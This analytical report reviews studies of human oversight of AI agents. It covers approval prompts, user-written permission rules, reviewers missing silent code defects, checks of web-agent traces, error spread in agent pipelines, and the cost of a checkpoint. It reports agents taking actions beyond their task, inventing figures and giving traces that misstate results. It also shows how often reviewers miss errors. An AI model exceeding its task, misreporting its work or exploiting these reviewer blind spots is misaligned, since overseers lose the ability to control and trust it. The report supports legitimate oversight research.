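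Another group of 35 people first set their own rules, choosing whether the assistant should act freely, ask, or never act in each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the excess actions than the group that was asked to approve each action (95% confidence interval 8 to 32).

The rules did little because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they were still prompted about 199 of the 245 excess actions, and they approved 133 of those. Their "never" rules blocked 31 actions automatically, and their "allow" rules let 15 run.

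Private information is the clearest case. The task didn't require the assistant to read any, so a "never" rule would have had no downside for the user. Even so, 23 of the 35 chose "ask", and 17 of those 23 then let it read their private messages.

It isn't clear why people who had written rules said yes more often. This may be partly because those most opposed to an action had already banned it, so the prompts went to people who were more willing to allow it. But the rule writers as a group let more excess actions through even when automatic blocks are counted, so this can't be the whole explanation. Perhaps writing a rule made participants feel that they had already dealt with the risk. Yan recruited 19 of the 35 later, without random assignment, but the gap was similar among the participants who were originally randomly assigned.

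### Why 13.6% and 59.6% can both be right

A third experiment's results fall between these two. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Those who saw a conventional approval prompt approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests. Those who saw the fullest display, which included the user's original instructions and the history behind the action, approved 24.2%.

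The table compares the three studies, using only the people who saw conventional prompts in the Hossain experiment and only those who approved every action in Yan's:

| | Anthropic | Hossain and colleagues | Yan |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1,053 | 20 | 34 |
| Prompts per person | Varied, over 50 for some | 12 | 18 |
| Harmful or excess actions per person | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| What people were there to do | Write code | Judge requests | Supervise an assistant |
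| Harmful or excess actions blocked | 13.6% | 45.0% | 59.6% |
| False rejections | Not reported | 8.3% | 5.9% |

The rarity of harmful actions could account for much of the difference. Yan's participants soon learned that the assistant overstepped, while Anthropic's testers saw one bad command in a whole session. In the 2005 visual search experiments, misses rose from 7% to 30% when targets were rare, an almost sixfold increase in the odds of a miss. If the odds changed as much for approval prompts, Yan's 59.6% would fall to about 21%. This is a rough illustration, since searching an image is very different from judging a purchase.

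Yan's data complicate this explanation. In a third group, a model approved eight of the required actions and asked participants about the other ten actions, seven of which were excess. Bad requests therefore made up 70% of the prompts these people saw, compared with 39% for people who were asked about every action, yet they blocked a slightly smaller share of them (53.9%). Rarity may matter only when bad requests are very rare, or people may have relaxed because a model had screened the requests for them.

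Session length explains less. Yan's participants answered 18 prompts and some of Anthropic's testers answered more than 50, but the testers refused only about 17% of dangerous commands even early in the session.

Wording probably matters too. Anyone can understand "Read your private messages", whereas a programmer has to know that `git reset --hard` can discard unsaved changes, and has to notice it among dozens of similar-looking lines. But plain wording doesn't help if the prompt leaves out the important fact. In one of Hossain's examples, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor. The user had said to send only summary totals, but the agent had built the report from the raw invoices, and a conventional prompt doesn't show this.

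The studies also counted different things as errors. Yan's study counted refusing the lounge pass as a block even if the participant just didn't want to spend $25 and hadn't noticed that the assistant had exceeded its task. Anthropic's testers had no such personal reason to refuse, and had to recognise the danger itself. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap between avoiding manipulation and noticing it. When 22 people supervised an agent on manipulative web pages, they avoided ten of 16 kinds of manipulation more often than when browsing alone, but noticed fewer manipulations.

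Perhaps the most important difference is what people thought their job was. Yan told participants to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and they spent about eight seconds on each. Anthropic's testers were there to code, and the approval prompts interrupted them. None of the three studies varied this separately, so we don't know how much of the gap it explains.

The 13.6% figure is probably the better guide for a programmer who approves commands while working on something else, though people who own the code may do somewhat better and long sessions may lower the rate. A rate nearer 60% is plausible when an assistant asks an attentive person a few plain questions about their own money and messages, but about four in ten unrequested actions would still go ahead.

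## Do people find the errors when they review an agent's finished work?

Someone who reviews finished work can read it, test it and compare it with the original request, so they should catch more errors than a programmer who sees a single command in an approval prompt. In experiments, reviewers of finished work have caught roughly 40% to 65% of the errors. People who missed an error were often about as confident as those who found one.

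### Code that passes its tests

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people write short Python functions with a coding agent. The agent put its code straight into the file, and the code had to pass automatic checks before participants could submit it. The researchers told participants that these checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could also read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent.

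Each participant did six tasks in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's first attempt was correct on one task, visibly failed the checks on another, and contained a silent defect on the third, meaning an error that triggers no warning and passes the tests. The researchers planted all the defects.

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with a recorded outcome (39%). They recognised four more but did not manage to fix them, so they detected about 45%. The number fixed varied a great deal between tasks:

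| Task | Silent defect | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total each member's bill | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different | 6 of 12 | 3.83 |
| Put a waiting list in order | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first-listed reading, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 |
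| List who attended each class | Leaves members out of every class after their first | 3 of 12 | 4.08 |
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges classes that run back to back | 1 of 12 | 4.08 |

The 39% is an average over these six defects, so a different six could have produced a much higher or lower figure. The figure also depends on who is checking. Beginners fixed 17% of the defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

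The catch rate in ordinary work could be lower, because four of the agent's six first attempts were wrong, which gave participants more reason to be suspicious than most users of a current coding agent have. It could also be higher, since nothing depended on the code in the study, and one participant admitted to putting in less effort because the tasks felt low-stakes.

### A billing error, step by step

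In the billing task, the function receives a list of charges and works out what each member owes. It should add approved charges, subtract refunds and ignore cancelled charges. The agent's version treats a refund like a cancellation and ignores it. Here is what three tests would show, with invented amounts:

| Test | Correct total | Agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| $40 approved | $40 | $40 |
| $40 approved, $25 cancelled | $40 | $40 |
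| $40 approved, $40 refunded | $0 | $40 |

The first test is a basic example of the kind the automatic checks cover. The second is sensible because cancellations are one of the special cases in the instructions, but the faulty code handles them correctly. A participant who stops after these two tests has done some real checking and has good reason to feel reassured.

Only the third test exposes the defect. To think of that test, the participant has to notice that refunds and cancellations need different treatment. They must then realise that $40 is the wrong answer, correct the code and run the test again. They could also find the defect by reading the code and comparing how it handles each kind of charge.

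### Where the checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got with each silent defect. The 43 defects that participants failed to fix break down as follows:

| How far the participant got | Defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
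| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, so skipped checks account for few of the misses. More than half of the misses came after general checks, such as running the supplied example again or asking the agent to "check" its own code. These checks take effort and show up in the logs, but they don't test for any particular kind of error.

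Participants had the most trouble thinking of a test that would expose the error, and did much better once they had the right evidence. They produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 tasks, recognised the defect in 30 of these and fixed it in 26. They fixed two more defects without a targeted test.

Participants fixed 18 of 35 defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They checked beyond the minimum about as often as before, but their checks produced revealing evidence in 57% of tasks, up from 42%. Between the rounds, the researchers had shown them how their first three solutions had actually performed, and one participant concluded that there might be "a trap in the questions". The improvement may have come from this feedback or from practice. The study can't separate the two because no group did a second round without feedback.

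### Confident and wrong

For 34 of the 43 missed defects (79%), participants rated their confidence that the finished code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence in the first round was 4.12 when they missed the defect and 4.30 when they fixed it. After the feedback, these averages fell only to 3.94 and 4.22. A team that sent work for a second review only when the first reviewer felt unsure would therefore let most of these defects through.

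Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a little more informative, averaging 4.14 for fixed defects and 3.49 for missed ones. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. But they gave these ratings afterwards, so finding a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

The clearest difference was in time spent. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone to making and testing the repair. Across tasks, more time also didn't mean more catches. The billing task had the most fixes and the shortest average time (6.1 minutes), while participants averaged 8.7 minutes on the back-to-back classes task and only one of the 12 fixed the defect.

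Participants in a larger experiment only had to judge code, so their times did not include repairs. Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026), in *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, asked 86 programmers to judge lines of code that state what must be true of a function's result. The programmers recognised 74% of the correct lines but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about the rate expected from guessing. They took 123 seconds on average when they spotted an incorrect line and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Finding an error therefore seems to take longer than missing one, but the gap is much smaller than five minutes.

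The programmers again rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong. Some also saw a comment explaining the line. Comments that left out part of what the line did raised average confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment, but did not make judgements more accurate.

### After a visible failure

An obvious mistake might make people more careful, though perhaps not for long. In interviews that Dissanayake and colleagues held before their experiment, one person said that an invented citation "snapped me out of it" and reminded them to verify things. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50%) that came straight after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 (9.1%) when one correct task came in between.

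One success may be enough to make people relax again, but the researchers call the evidence suggestive. The two groups had only 12 and six participants, and the tasks varied in difficulty, though the difference between the groups remained significant after the researchers adjusted for the tasks (*p* = 0.02).

There are two further reasons for doubt. Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in a round, so if the extra care wore off, the rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. The published counts also disagree slightly. The two groups' fixes after a visible failure, 12 and 1, add up to 13, but the study's overall total implies 14. If the missing fix belongs to the smaller group, its rate doubles to 18%, and a simple comparison of the two groups is no longer significant (*p* = 0.14). The 9.1% figure therefore justifies a larger experiment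 but is too weak to support a rule about when reviewers need a reminder.

### Checking a web agent's steps

A reviewer can run finished code, but to check a price or a list of recipes reported by a web agent, they have to look at where it came from. Magentic-UI helps by keeping a trace of the agent's steps, with descriptions and screenshots. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues ran three studies of how well people find errors this way, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm.

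In the first study, participants gave the agent three jobs to do at once and could step in while it worked. The final result was wrong in 1 of 9 attempts to order a pizza, 5 of 10 attempts to list a website's tuna appetisers, and 10 of 12 attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The study didn't count the errors that participants caught along the way.

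The errors in the aquarium task were easy to overlook. In six attempts, the agent could not find the youth price and used an estimate. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. Only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't using the official website and decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

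The trace could also be wrong. In the failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The trace showed three items in the cart, and the participant believed it, although the cart in the browser held only two.

Participants found the full trace long and repetitive, so the second study tried three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. Another, Citation, was a written summary with links to screenshots. The third, Specification, was a checklist of requirements for the answer, with a list of the agent's assumptions.

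| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

People did best with the checklist but also took the longest with it. Each display had its own three tasks, only two of which had wrong answers. The flowchart's tasks may have been harder.

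### A better display and the same number of errors

For the third study, the researchers built an interface around the checklist and linked every item to the relevant part of the trace. Each participant judged four answers with this interface and four with the ordinary trace. Half of the answers were wrong.

Accuracy was 72.9% with the ordinary trace and 77.1% with the new interface, or 35 and 37 correct judgements out of 48. The published averages are detailed enough to reconstruct where those two extra judgements came from:

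| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time to reject a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence after accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence after accepting a right answer (1 to 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface had no effect on the catch rate, which was 54% in both conditions. The small gain in accuracy came entirely from fewer false rejections.

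The new interface's effect on confidence is more worrying. With the ordinary trace, people who accepted a wrong answer were noticeably less sure than people who accepted a right one, so their doubts were some indication that the answer was wrong. With the new interface, both groups were equally sure. The green ticks on the checklist may be partly responsible. The researchers prepared the checklists by hand but followed the agent's account, so they ticked requirements that the agent wrongly claimed to have met.

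These comparisons rest on 11 missed errors in each condition. The confidence interval for the rise in confidence barely excludes zero, and the interval for time saved includes zero. But a later experiment with a different interface also found a gain in speed. In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) gave 14 people live copies of the web pages an agent had relied on, with the important passages highlighted. The tool significantly reduced the time they spent and the effort they reported on tasks they got right.

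### Why a reasonable-looking process is persuasive

In the second study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked sensible. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct."

This doesn't reveal much about an agent that plans well but makes mistakes in the details, though it is a natural way to judge a colleague's work. For the aquarium, a good plan is to find the daily prices, multiply by four visits, find the price of the passes and subtract. The agent can follow every step of this plan and still use a youth price it made up.

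The general point can be put as a formula. After seeing the process,

odds that the answer is wrong = odds before × P(process looks reasonable if the answer is wrong) / P(process looks reasonable if the answer is right).

Suppose 30% of an agent's answers are wrong, and its process looks reasonable in 90% of the wrong cases and 95% of the right ones (the numbers are invented). A reviewer who sees a reasonable process should lower their estimate of the chance of error only from 30% to 29%. People seem to find a reasonable process far more reassuring than this small change justifies.

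Reviewers also tend to check what is easiest to check. In the third study, nine of the 12 participants checked things that are clearly right or wrong, such as arithmetic, and participants often missed an error elsewhere. Correct arithmetic then gives reviewers another reason to trust the answer.

The important details are also hard to find. Zhang and colleagues examined 96 records of web agents at work and found that only about three of the 12 steps in an average record were needed to verify the answer. The others were mostly page loading, scrolling and failed attempts. A summary removes this clutter, but it can remove the step that went wrong too. Neither a summary nor a full record easily shows what the agent failed to do, such as scroll down to the rest of a list of recipes.

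*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested the effect of visible reasoning more directly. High-school graduates, in groups of 25, judged an LLM's answers to science and mathematics exam problems that were too hard for them to solve. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw only the answer accepted 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw the model's reasoning accepted 76% and about 55%. People shown a one-sided argument for the answer accepted about 58% of the wrong ones. The paper concludes that reasoning traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are right, but in these figures the reasoning mainly helped people recognise right answers. It didn't help them reject wrong ones, which is a reviewer's job.

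### What happens in software teams

Software companies rarely know how many errors their reviewers miss, so they rely on indirect signs. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out to double its output with AI, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of human reviewers grew by only half. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Throughout the period, humans approved about half of all pull requests without commenting. Meanwhile, the share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

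Reviewers were probably reading less closely than before. Each had about twice as many pull requests to handle, and the typical reviewer approved about twice as many changes without comment while writing no more comments than before. Some of those silent approvals may still have come from people who read everything and found nothing wrong.

Yet the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. If weaker review had let through many serious, obvious failures, that share should have risen. The result is reasonable evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, and He and colleagues interpret it that way.

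An unchanged error rate after review doesn't show that reviewers were catching as many errors as before, because there may have been fewer to catch. If 10% of changes contain an error and review catches 60% of them, 4% of changes are still wrong afterwards. If better tools mean that only 5% contain an error, but review catches only 20% of them, 4% are still wrong. The automated reviewers may also have caught errors that people used to catch.

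Counting reverts also misses many errors. Developers can't undo a change until someone notices the problem it caused, so a silent defect like the ignored refunds could remain for months. Developers also often repair a bug with a new change instead of undoing the old one. He et al. estimate that, at the level of AI use reached by April 2026, bug fixes per developer had grown 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests and 1.4-fold for reverts. They couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old bugs or new ones. However, developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature.

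Tracing known bugs back to the changes that introduced them is a more direct measure. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) did this for merged pull requests and found that agents' changes had introduced bugs less often than people's, though the difference was statistically significant in only one of the quarters it compared. The result is mildly encouraging about merged code, but it includes only bugs that somebody later found. It also doesn't show whether agents introduced fewer bugs or reviewers caught more of them.

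In open-source projects, an agent's work may get no human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests written by AI agents and found that 61% received no review. Most of the rest were reviewed only by other AI agents, and a person took part in reviewing only about 16% of the total. Of the comments people wrote, 28% were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix a failed test. A project can therefore have many review comments even when few people have judged the code.

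People find some bugs only after review. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) collected real bugs that people had confirmed, traced each to the pull request that introduced it, and tested whether AI reviewers could find it there. The best reviewer found 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before merging, but only 64.2% of those that people had found after merging.

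## Where should a checkpoint sit, and when is it worth its cost?

The best position for a checkpoint depends on where errors arise, how far they spread, and whether later steps make them harder to see. Reviewers of finished work miss many errors. An earlier checkpoint gives the reviewer less to read and mistakes less time to spread, but the reviewer can't see errors that later steps will make. Every checkpoint also takes up a reviewer's time.

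### How far an early error travels

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, tested six popular frameworks for running teams of LLM agents by planting one false statement in the first agent's instructions. The statement was a plausible but outdated notice that a data source had moved. In five of the six frameworks, every agent ended up relying on it, even in teams with a reviewer agent.

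How an error spread depended on how the agents were connected. In a chain, it moved forward one step at a time. Where a central agent handed out work to the others, it reached nearly all of them as soon as the central agent accepted it. In LangGraph, an error that started with the central agent reached 100% of the team, compared with 9.7% for one that started with an ordinary worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A checkpoint is therefore more valuable on an output that many later steps will read than on one that few will read.

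An error planted in agents' instructions may spread more easily than an ordinary mistake, because agents are supposed to follow their instructions. Xie and colleagues also argue that late corrections face more resistance, but their evidence is weak. A correction in round two came after 1.0 rounds of contaminated output, and one in round six came after 3.9. This measure counts the bad output produced before the correction, so it rises with delay. It indicates how much work someone would have to redo, but not whether the agents resist correction.

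Chen, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *OrchestraBench*, planted errors early in chains of arithmetic. On average, a hidden error made 0.93 later steps wrong in a three-step chain and 4.67 in a seven-step chain. Some of this is inevitable, as they acknowledge, because a calculation that starts from a wrong number gives a wrong result. More interestingly, when a tool visibly failed, the model did the calculation itself and got the right answer every time, but it never recovered when an earlier result was silently corrupted. Retrying the step only reproduced the error.

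### Can later steps repair an error?

In one experiment, errors decreased as answers passed from one model to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three models write and revise answers on topics such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. They scored each version from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more false or unsupported content. In chains of three, the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272. Of the claims they traced from one model to the next, 35.2% were corrected, 19.4% became less wrong, 21.3% stayed wrong and 7.3% got worse.

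Some of the improvement may come from the choice of models. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote first in the main runs and that Llama 3 always wrote last in the chains of three. When GPT-5.3 wrote last, the final score was about 0.33, worse than 0.272 but better than the 0.42 it scored when writing first. So the later models probably repaired some errors. They also removed some true statements, and factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769.

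These results are compatible with the other two studies. Each of Jamshidi's models received the original question and every earlier answer, and was asked to improve the same answer. In the interview pipeline, the step that writes questions receives only the new résumé, so it cannot check the certificate against the source material. A good place for a checkpoint is therefore just before the pipeline stops passing on the source material.

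### Do later steps make an error harder to see?

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested this with a four-agent pipeline that writes financial reports. The first agent takes figures from company filings, the second calculates changes and ratios, the third writes a narrative, and the fourth checks it for consistency without seeing the filings. Singh and Pawar altered 346 figures right after the first step, most by 15% to 40%.

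In their example, Boeing's cost of goods sold appears as $71.2 billion instead of $63.1 billion. The second agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an 8.3% rise, the third attributes the rise to supply-chain problems, and the fourth describes the reasoning as sound.

They then measured how many of the altered figures two automatic checkers could detect after each step:

| Output of | GPT-4o without the filings | Program with the correct figures |
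|---|---|---|
| Step 1 (figures) | 72.0% | 91.9% |
| Step 2 (calculations) | 60.4% | 73.1% |
| Step 3 (narrative) | 53.2% | 65.0% |
| Step 4 (consistency check) | 50.9% | 67.1% |

Both checkers did worse on later outputs, and the largest drop came when the figures turned into calculations. But some errors may have disappeared rather than become harder to see. In a second experiment with a different model, 39% of the altered figures were missing from the final report even though nobody had checked anything.

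That experiment also compared where to put the check. When a number-matching program ran at every handoff, 16.2% of the altered figures survived to the end. When it ran only at the end, 58.4% survived, compared with 60.7% with no check. Singh and Pawar conclude that the timing of verification matters more than whether it happens. However, their final check could only flag errors, not correct them, so it had almost no chance of lowering the survival rate. A final check that sent the report back for repair would surely have done better.

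They also advise against spending money on a check at the third handoff, where the program detected only 10.7% of the errors, compared with 75.4% at the first and 51.7% at the second. These are percentages of all 346 errors, including those that earlier checks had already removed. Only about a quarter of the altered figures were still in the text by the third handoff. Counting only the errors still present at each handoff, the checks detected roughly 78%, 74% and 43%, so the third was still the weakest, but 10.7% greatly understates its detection rate.

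No people took part in these tests, but a human reviewer would probably also find the wrong figure more easily in a list beside the filing than in a paragraph about supply chains, where they would first have to work out which numbers the 8.3% came from.

### A five-step example

Suppose that a pipeline has five steps and that each adds a serious error with probability 5%. A run is free of errors only if all five steps are, so

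share of faulty runs = 1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.

A final check that catches 60% of the faulty runs leaves 40% of them, or 9.0% of all runs. A check after step two might catch more, say 80%, because there is less to read. The first two steps make 9.75% of runs faulty, and this check leaves 1.95%. But the last three steps then add new errors, so

share of faulty runs = 1 − (1 − 0.0195) × 0.95³ = 15.9%.

The team could also add a second final check. If it catches 60% of the faulty runs the first one missed, 3.6% of all runs remain faulty. It will probably catch fewer, because two reviewers tend to miss the same errors. If it catches only 30%, 6.3% of all runs remain faulty.

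| Checkpoints | Faulty runs remaining |
|---|---|
| None | 22.6% |
| After step two | 15.9% |
| At the end | 9.0% |
| After step two and at the end | 6.4% |
| Two at the end, second catches 30% of the rest | 6.3% |
| Two at the end, second catches 60% of the rest | 3.6% |

Even a perfect check after step two would leave 14.3% of runs faulty, because later steps introduce new errors. The early check would beat the final one here only if the final check's catch rate were below about 30%.

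The early check does better if most errors arise early. If the first two steps each go wrong 10% of the time and the other three each go wrong 1% of the time, the early check leaves 6.7% of runs faulty and the final check leaves 8.6%. A team with only one reviewer therefore needs to know where its errors arise before deciding where to put the check.

The example assumes that errors at different steps are independent, that no later step repairs them, and that a caught run is fully corrected without new errors. It also assumes that the final check catches an error from step one as easily as one from step five, which is doubtful given Singh and Pawar's results. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes a simple model, not fitted to data, in which earlier errors make later steps more likely to fail. This would add errors to runs that are already faulty, but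 the share of faulty runs would stay at 22.6%, because a run counts as faulty from its first error.

Each additional check also brings less benefit. If a final review takes ten minutes, the first reviewer spends about 74 minutes for each faulty run caught, and a second reviewer who catches 30% of the remaining faulty runs spends about six hours for each one caught.

### Many checks in sequence: radiotherapy

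Clinics that treat cancer with radiation use many checks in sequence. In *Quality Control Quantification (QCQ)* (2012), Ford and colleagues examined 4,407 incidents that staff at two academic clinics had reported. None had harmed a patient, but 292 could have been serious. The researchers worked out which of 15 common checks could have revealed each of those 292.

The most effective check was a physicist's review of the treatment plan before treatment began, which could have revealed 63% of these incidents. Each of the other 14 checks could have revealed fewer than half. *Computer automation for physics chart check should be adopted in clinic* ranks the physicists' weekly chart review second.

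A combination of seven checks could have revealed 97% of the errors, and adding more checks did not raise that figure. The best combination included different kinds of evidence, such as a physician's reading of the plan, radiation measurements during treatment and a pause by the therapists before they start the beam. One widely used check, a quality test before intensity-modulated treatment, added little, probably because it tests whether the machine delivers the plan correctly and can therefore miss errors in the plan itself.

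These percentages show how many errors the checks could have caught if the people doing them had missed nothing. *Development and validation of a checklist*, a later paper, reports the 97% as errors actually detected, which makes the system sound much safer than the study showed.

Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) measured the difference in *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors*, using 356 potentially serious near misses that began before the physicist's review. The review caught or could have caught 180 of them (51%). Of those, 125 went through the review, and the physicists caught 47 (38%). In terms of the four-part formula for a catch, about half of the errors were visible, and reviewers noticed and correctly judged about four in ten of the visible errors that went through review.

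If a single check typically catches 38% of the errors it could detect, several checks are still much better than one. In Ford's data, a serious incident was detectable by an average of four of the 15 checks. If four checks each had a 38% chance of catching an error and their misses were independent, the error would get past all four about 15% of the time. It would get past them more often if the checks tend to miss the same errors.

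Both studies depend on incidents that staff reported, so they leave out errors that nobody noticed. Physicists may also fix some errors during the review without reporting them, which would make the 38% figure too low. In a separate test cited by the checklist paper, physicists found 67% of 113 errors in a set of treatment plans.

### Zhu's formula for dividing attention

A reviewer's time at one checkpoint is time not spent supervising the rest of the work. Zhu and colleagues, who tested human gates in automated social science, derived a formula for this choice. For each step of the pipeline, a researcher has one unit of attention. They spend a share λ at that step's gate and the rest, 1 − λ, on general oversight of the workflow. The best share is

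λ = (1 / ψA) × ln(χ × *n* × ψA / ψZ).

Here *n* is the number of candidate outputs the model produces for the step before choosing the best, such as five possible research questions. χ (chi) rises as the candidates become more similar in quality. ψA and ψZ (psi) measure how productive attention is at the gate and in general oversight, respectively, and ln is the natural logarithm.

The formula comes from an equation for the quality *Q* of the step's output:

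ln *Q* = constant + ψZ × (1 − λ) − χ × *n* × e^(−ψA × λ).

The middle term is the benefit of general oversight. The last term is the burden of coordinating the candidates. Attention at the gate reduces this burden, with diminishing returns. At the best share of attention for the gate, moving a little more there would gain as much as it would lose elsewhere.

Suppose χ = 1, ψA = 3 and ψZ = 2. The researcher should spend 67% of their attention at the gate when there are five candidates and 14% when there is one. The step should have no gate when χ × *n* × ψA is no greater than ψZ, because the logarithm is then zero or negative. With one candidate, this would happen if general oversight became productive enough to raise ψZ to 3.

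Zhu and colleagues assumed this form, the simplest equation that fitted their qualitative argument, and their experiment did not estimate any of the four quantities. The equation has some odd consequences. The more alike the candidates are, the more attention the gate should get, although one might expect predictable output to need less checking. The model's familiarity with the task does not affect the best share, even though the same theory predicts that gates will reduce failures most on unfamiliar tasks.

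The formula also leaves out the reviewer's catch rate, the harm an error would do and the price of the reviewer's time. It may help someone think about how to divide a fixed amount of attention, but they can't use it to decide whether a checkpoint is worth paying for.

### What a check costs

Hospitals have measured the time and money spent on checking better than software companies have. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, the study of nine wards in Sydney, found that each double-check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Westbrook estimates that second checks at one children's hospital take about 300 nursing hours a day and cost about A$4.5 million a year in salaries. This estimate doesn't include the effects of interrupting the second nurse or making patients wait longer for pain relief.

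In the 1992 trial on geriatric wards, double-checking prevented about one recorded error per 1,160 doses. At the 6.4 minutes per check given above, 1,160 checks would take about 124 hours, or roughly A$5,000 of nursing time at the hourly cost that Westbrook's figures imply. The trial recorded only a small part of the errors, so the true cost per prevented error could be much lower. Whether that cost is worth paying depends on how serious the error would have been, which could range from a late vitamin to a tenfold overdose.

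### When a check pays for itself

In a cost-benefit comparison, *p* is the probability that an item is wrong, *k* is the catch rate, and *L* is the avoidable loss, the harm that a correction at the checkpoint would prevent. *T* is the cost of the reviewer's time, *f* is the false rejection rate, and *R* is the cost of one false rejection.

Without a check, the expected loss per item is *p* × *L*. With a check, it is

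*T* + *p* × (1 − *k*) × *L* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*.

The first part is the review itself, the second is the harm from errors the reviewer misses, and the third is the cost of blocking correct work. The check pays when this total is less than *p* × *L*, which simplifies to

*p* × *k* × *L* > *T* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *R*.

A checkpoint is worth its cost when the error probability times the catch rate times the avoidable loss, *L*, exceeds the cost of the review time plus the expected cost of false rejections. Because *L* includes only avoidable loss, it may be close to zero even for a serious error if the harm has already happened or a later automatic test would catch the error anyway.

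*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) derives a similar rule, under which a document should go to a person only if the model's probability of being right is below 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*, where *r* is the probability of an error after review, *c* is the cost of review and *L* is the loss from an error. If reviewers leave 3% of documents wrong and a review costs 2% as much as an error, a document should go to a person only if the model has less than a 95% chance of getting it right.

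False rejections matter more as errors become rarer. Suppose a reviewer catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct items. If 20% of items are wrong, the reviewer blocks one correct item for every three errors caught. If only 1% are wrong, the reviewer blocks about eight correct items for every error caught. *The More the Better?* (2026) found the same effect when it compared a team of LLM agents with a single agent at reviewing financial memos. On most models, the team caught more defects but raised more false alarms. In the test memos, this trade was worthwhile if a missed defect cost at least 0.4 to 1.3 times as much as a false alarm. If only 1% to 5% of items had defects, that threshold would be roughly 10 to 60 times higher.

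*Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that a team that can't review everything should prioritize items by the likelihood of an error, its impact, the resources a review takes and whether the reviewer can do anything about the error. In the paper's benchmark, this ranking beat one based on risk alone on one measure and roughly matched it on another, but the result depends on the paper's assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

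### One reversible action and one irreversible action

Suppose an agent needs approval to edit a file in a project that keeps old versions and, later, to delete customer records that have no backup. Each action has a 2% chance of being wrong. The reviewer, whose time is worth $60 an hour, catches 60% of errors and wrongly rejects 5% of correct actions. All these figures are invented.

A bad edit costs $5 because it takes five minutes to undo, while a bad deletion costs $20,000. The reviewer spends 15 seconds checking the edit and five minutes checking the deletion. Wrongly rejecting the edit costs $2, and wrongly rejecting the deletion costs $50.

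| Per action | Edit the file | Delete the records |
|---|---|---|
| Expected saving (*p* × *k* × *L*) | $0.06 | $240 |
| Review time | $0.25 | $5.00 |
| Expected cost of false rejections | $0.10 | $2.45 |
| Does the check pay? | No | Yes |

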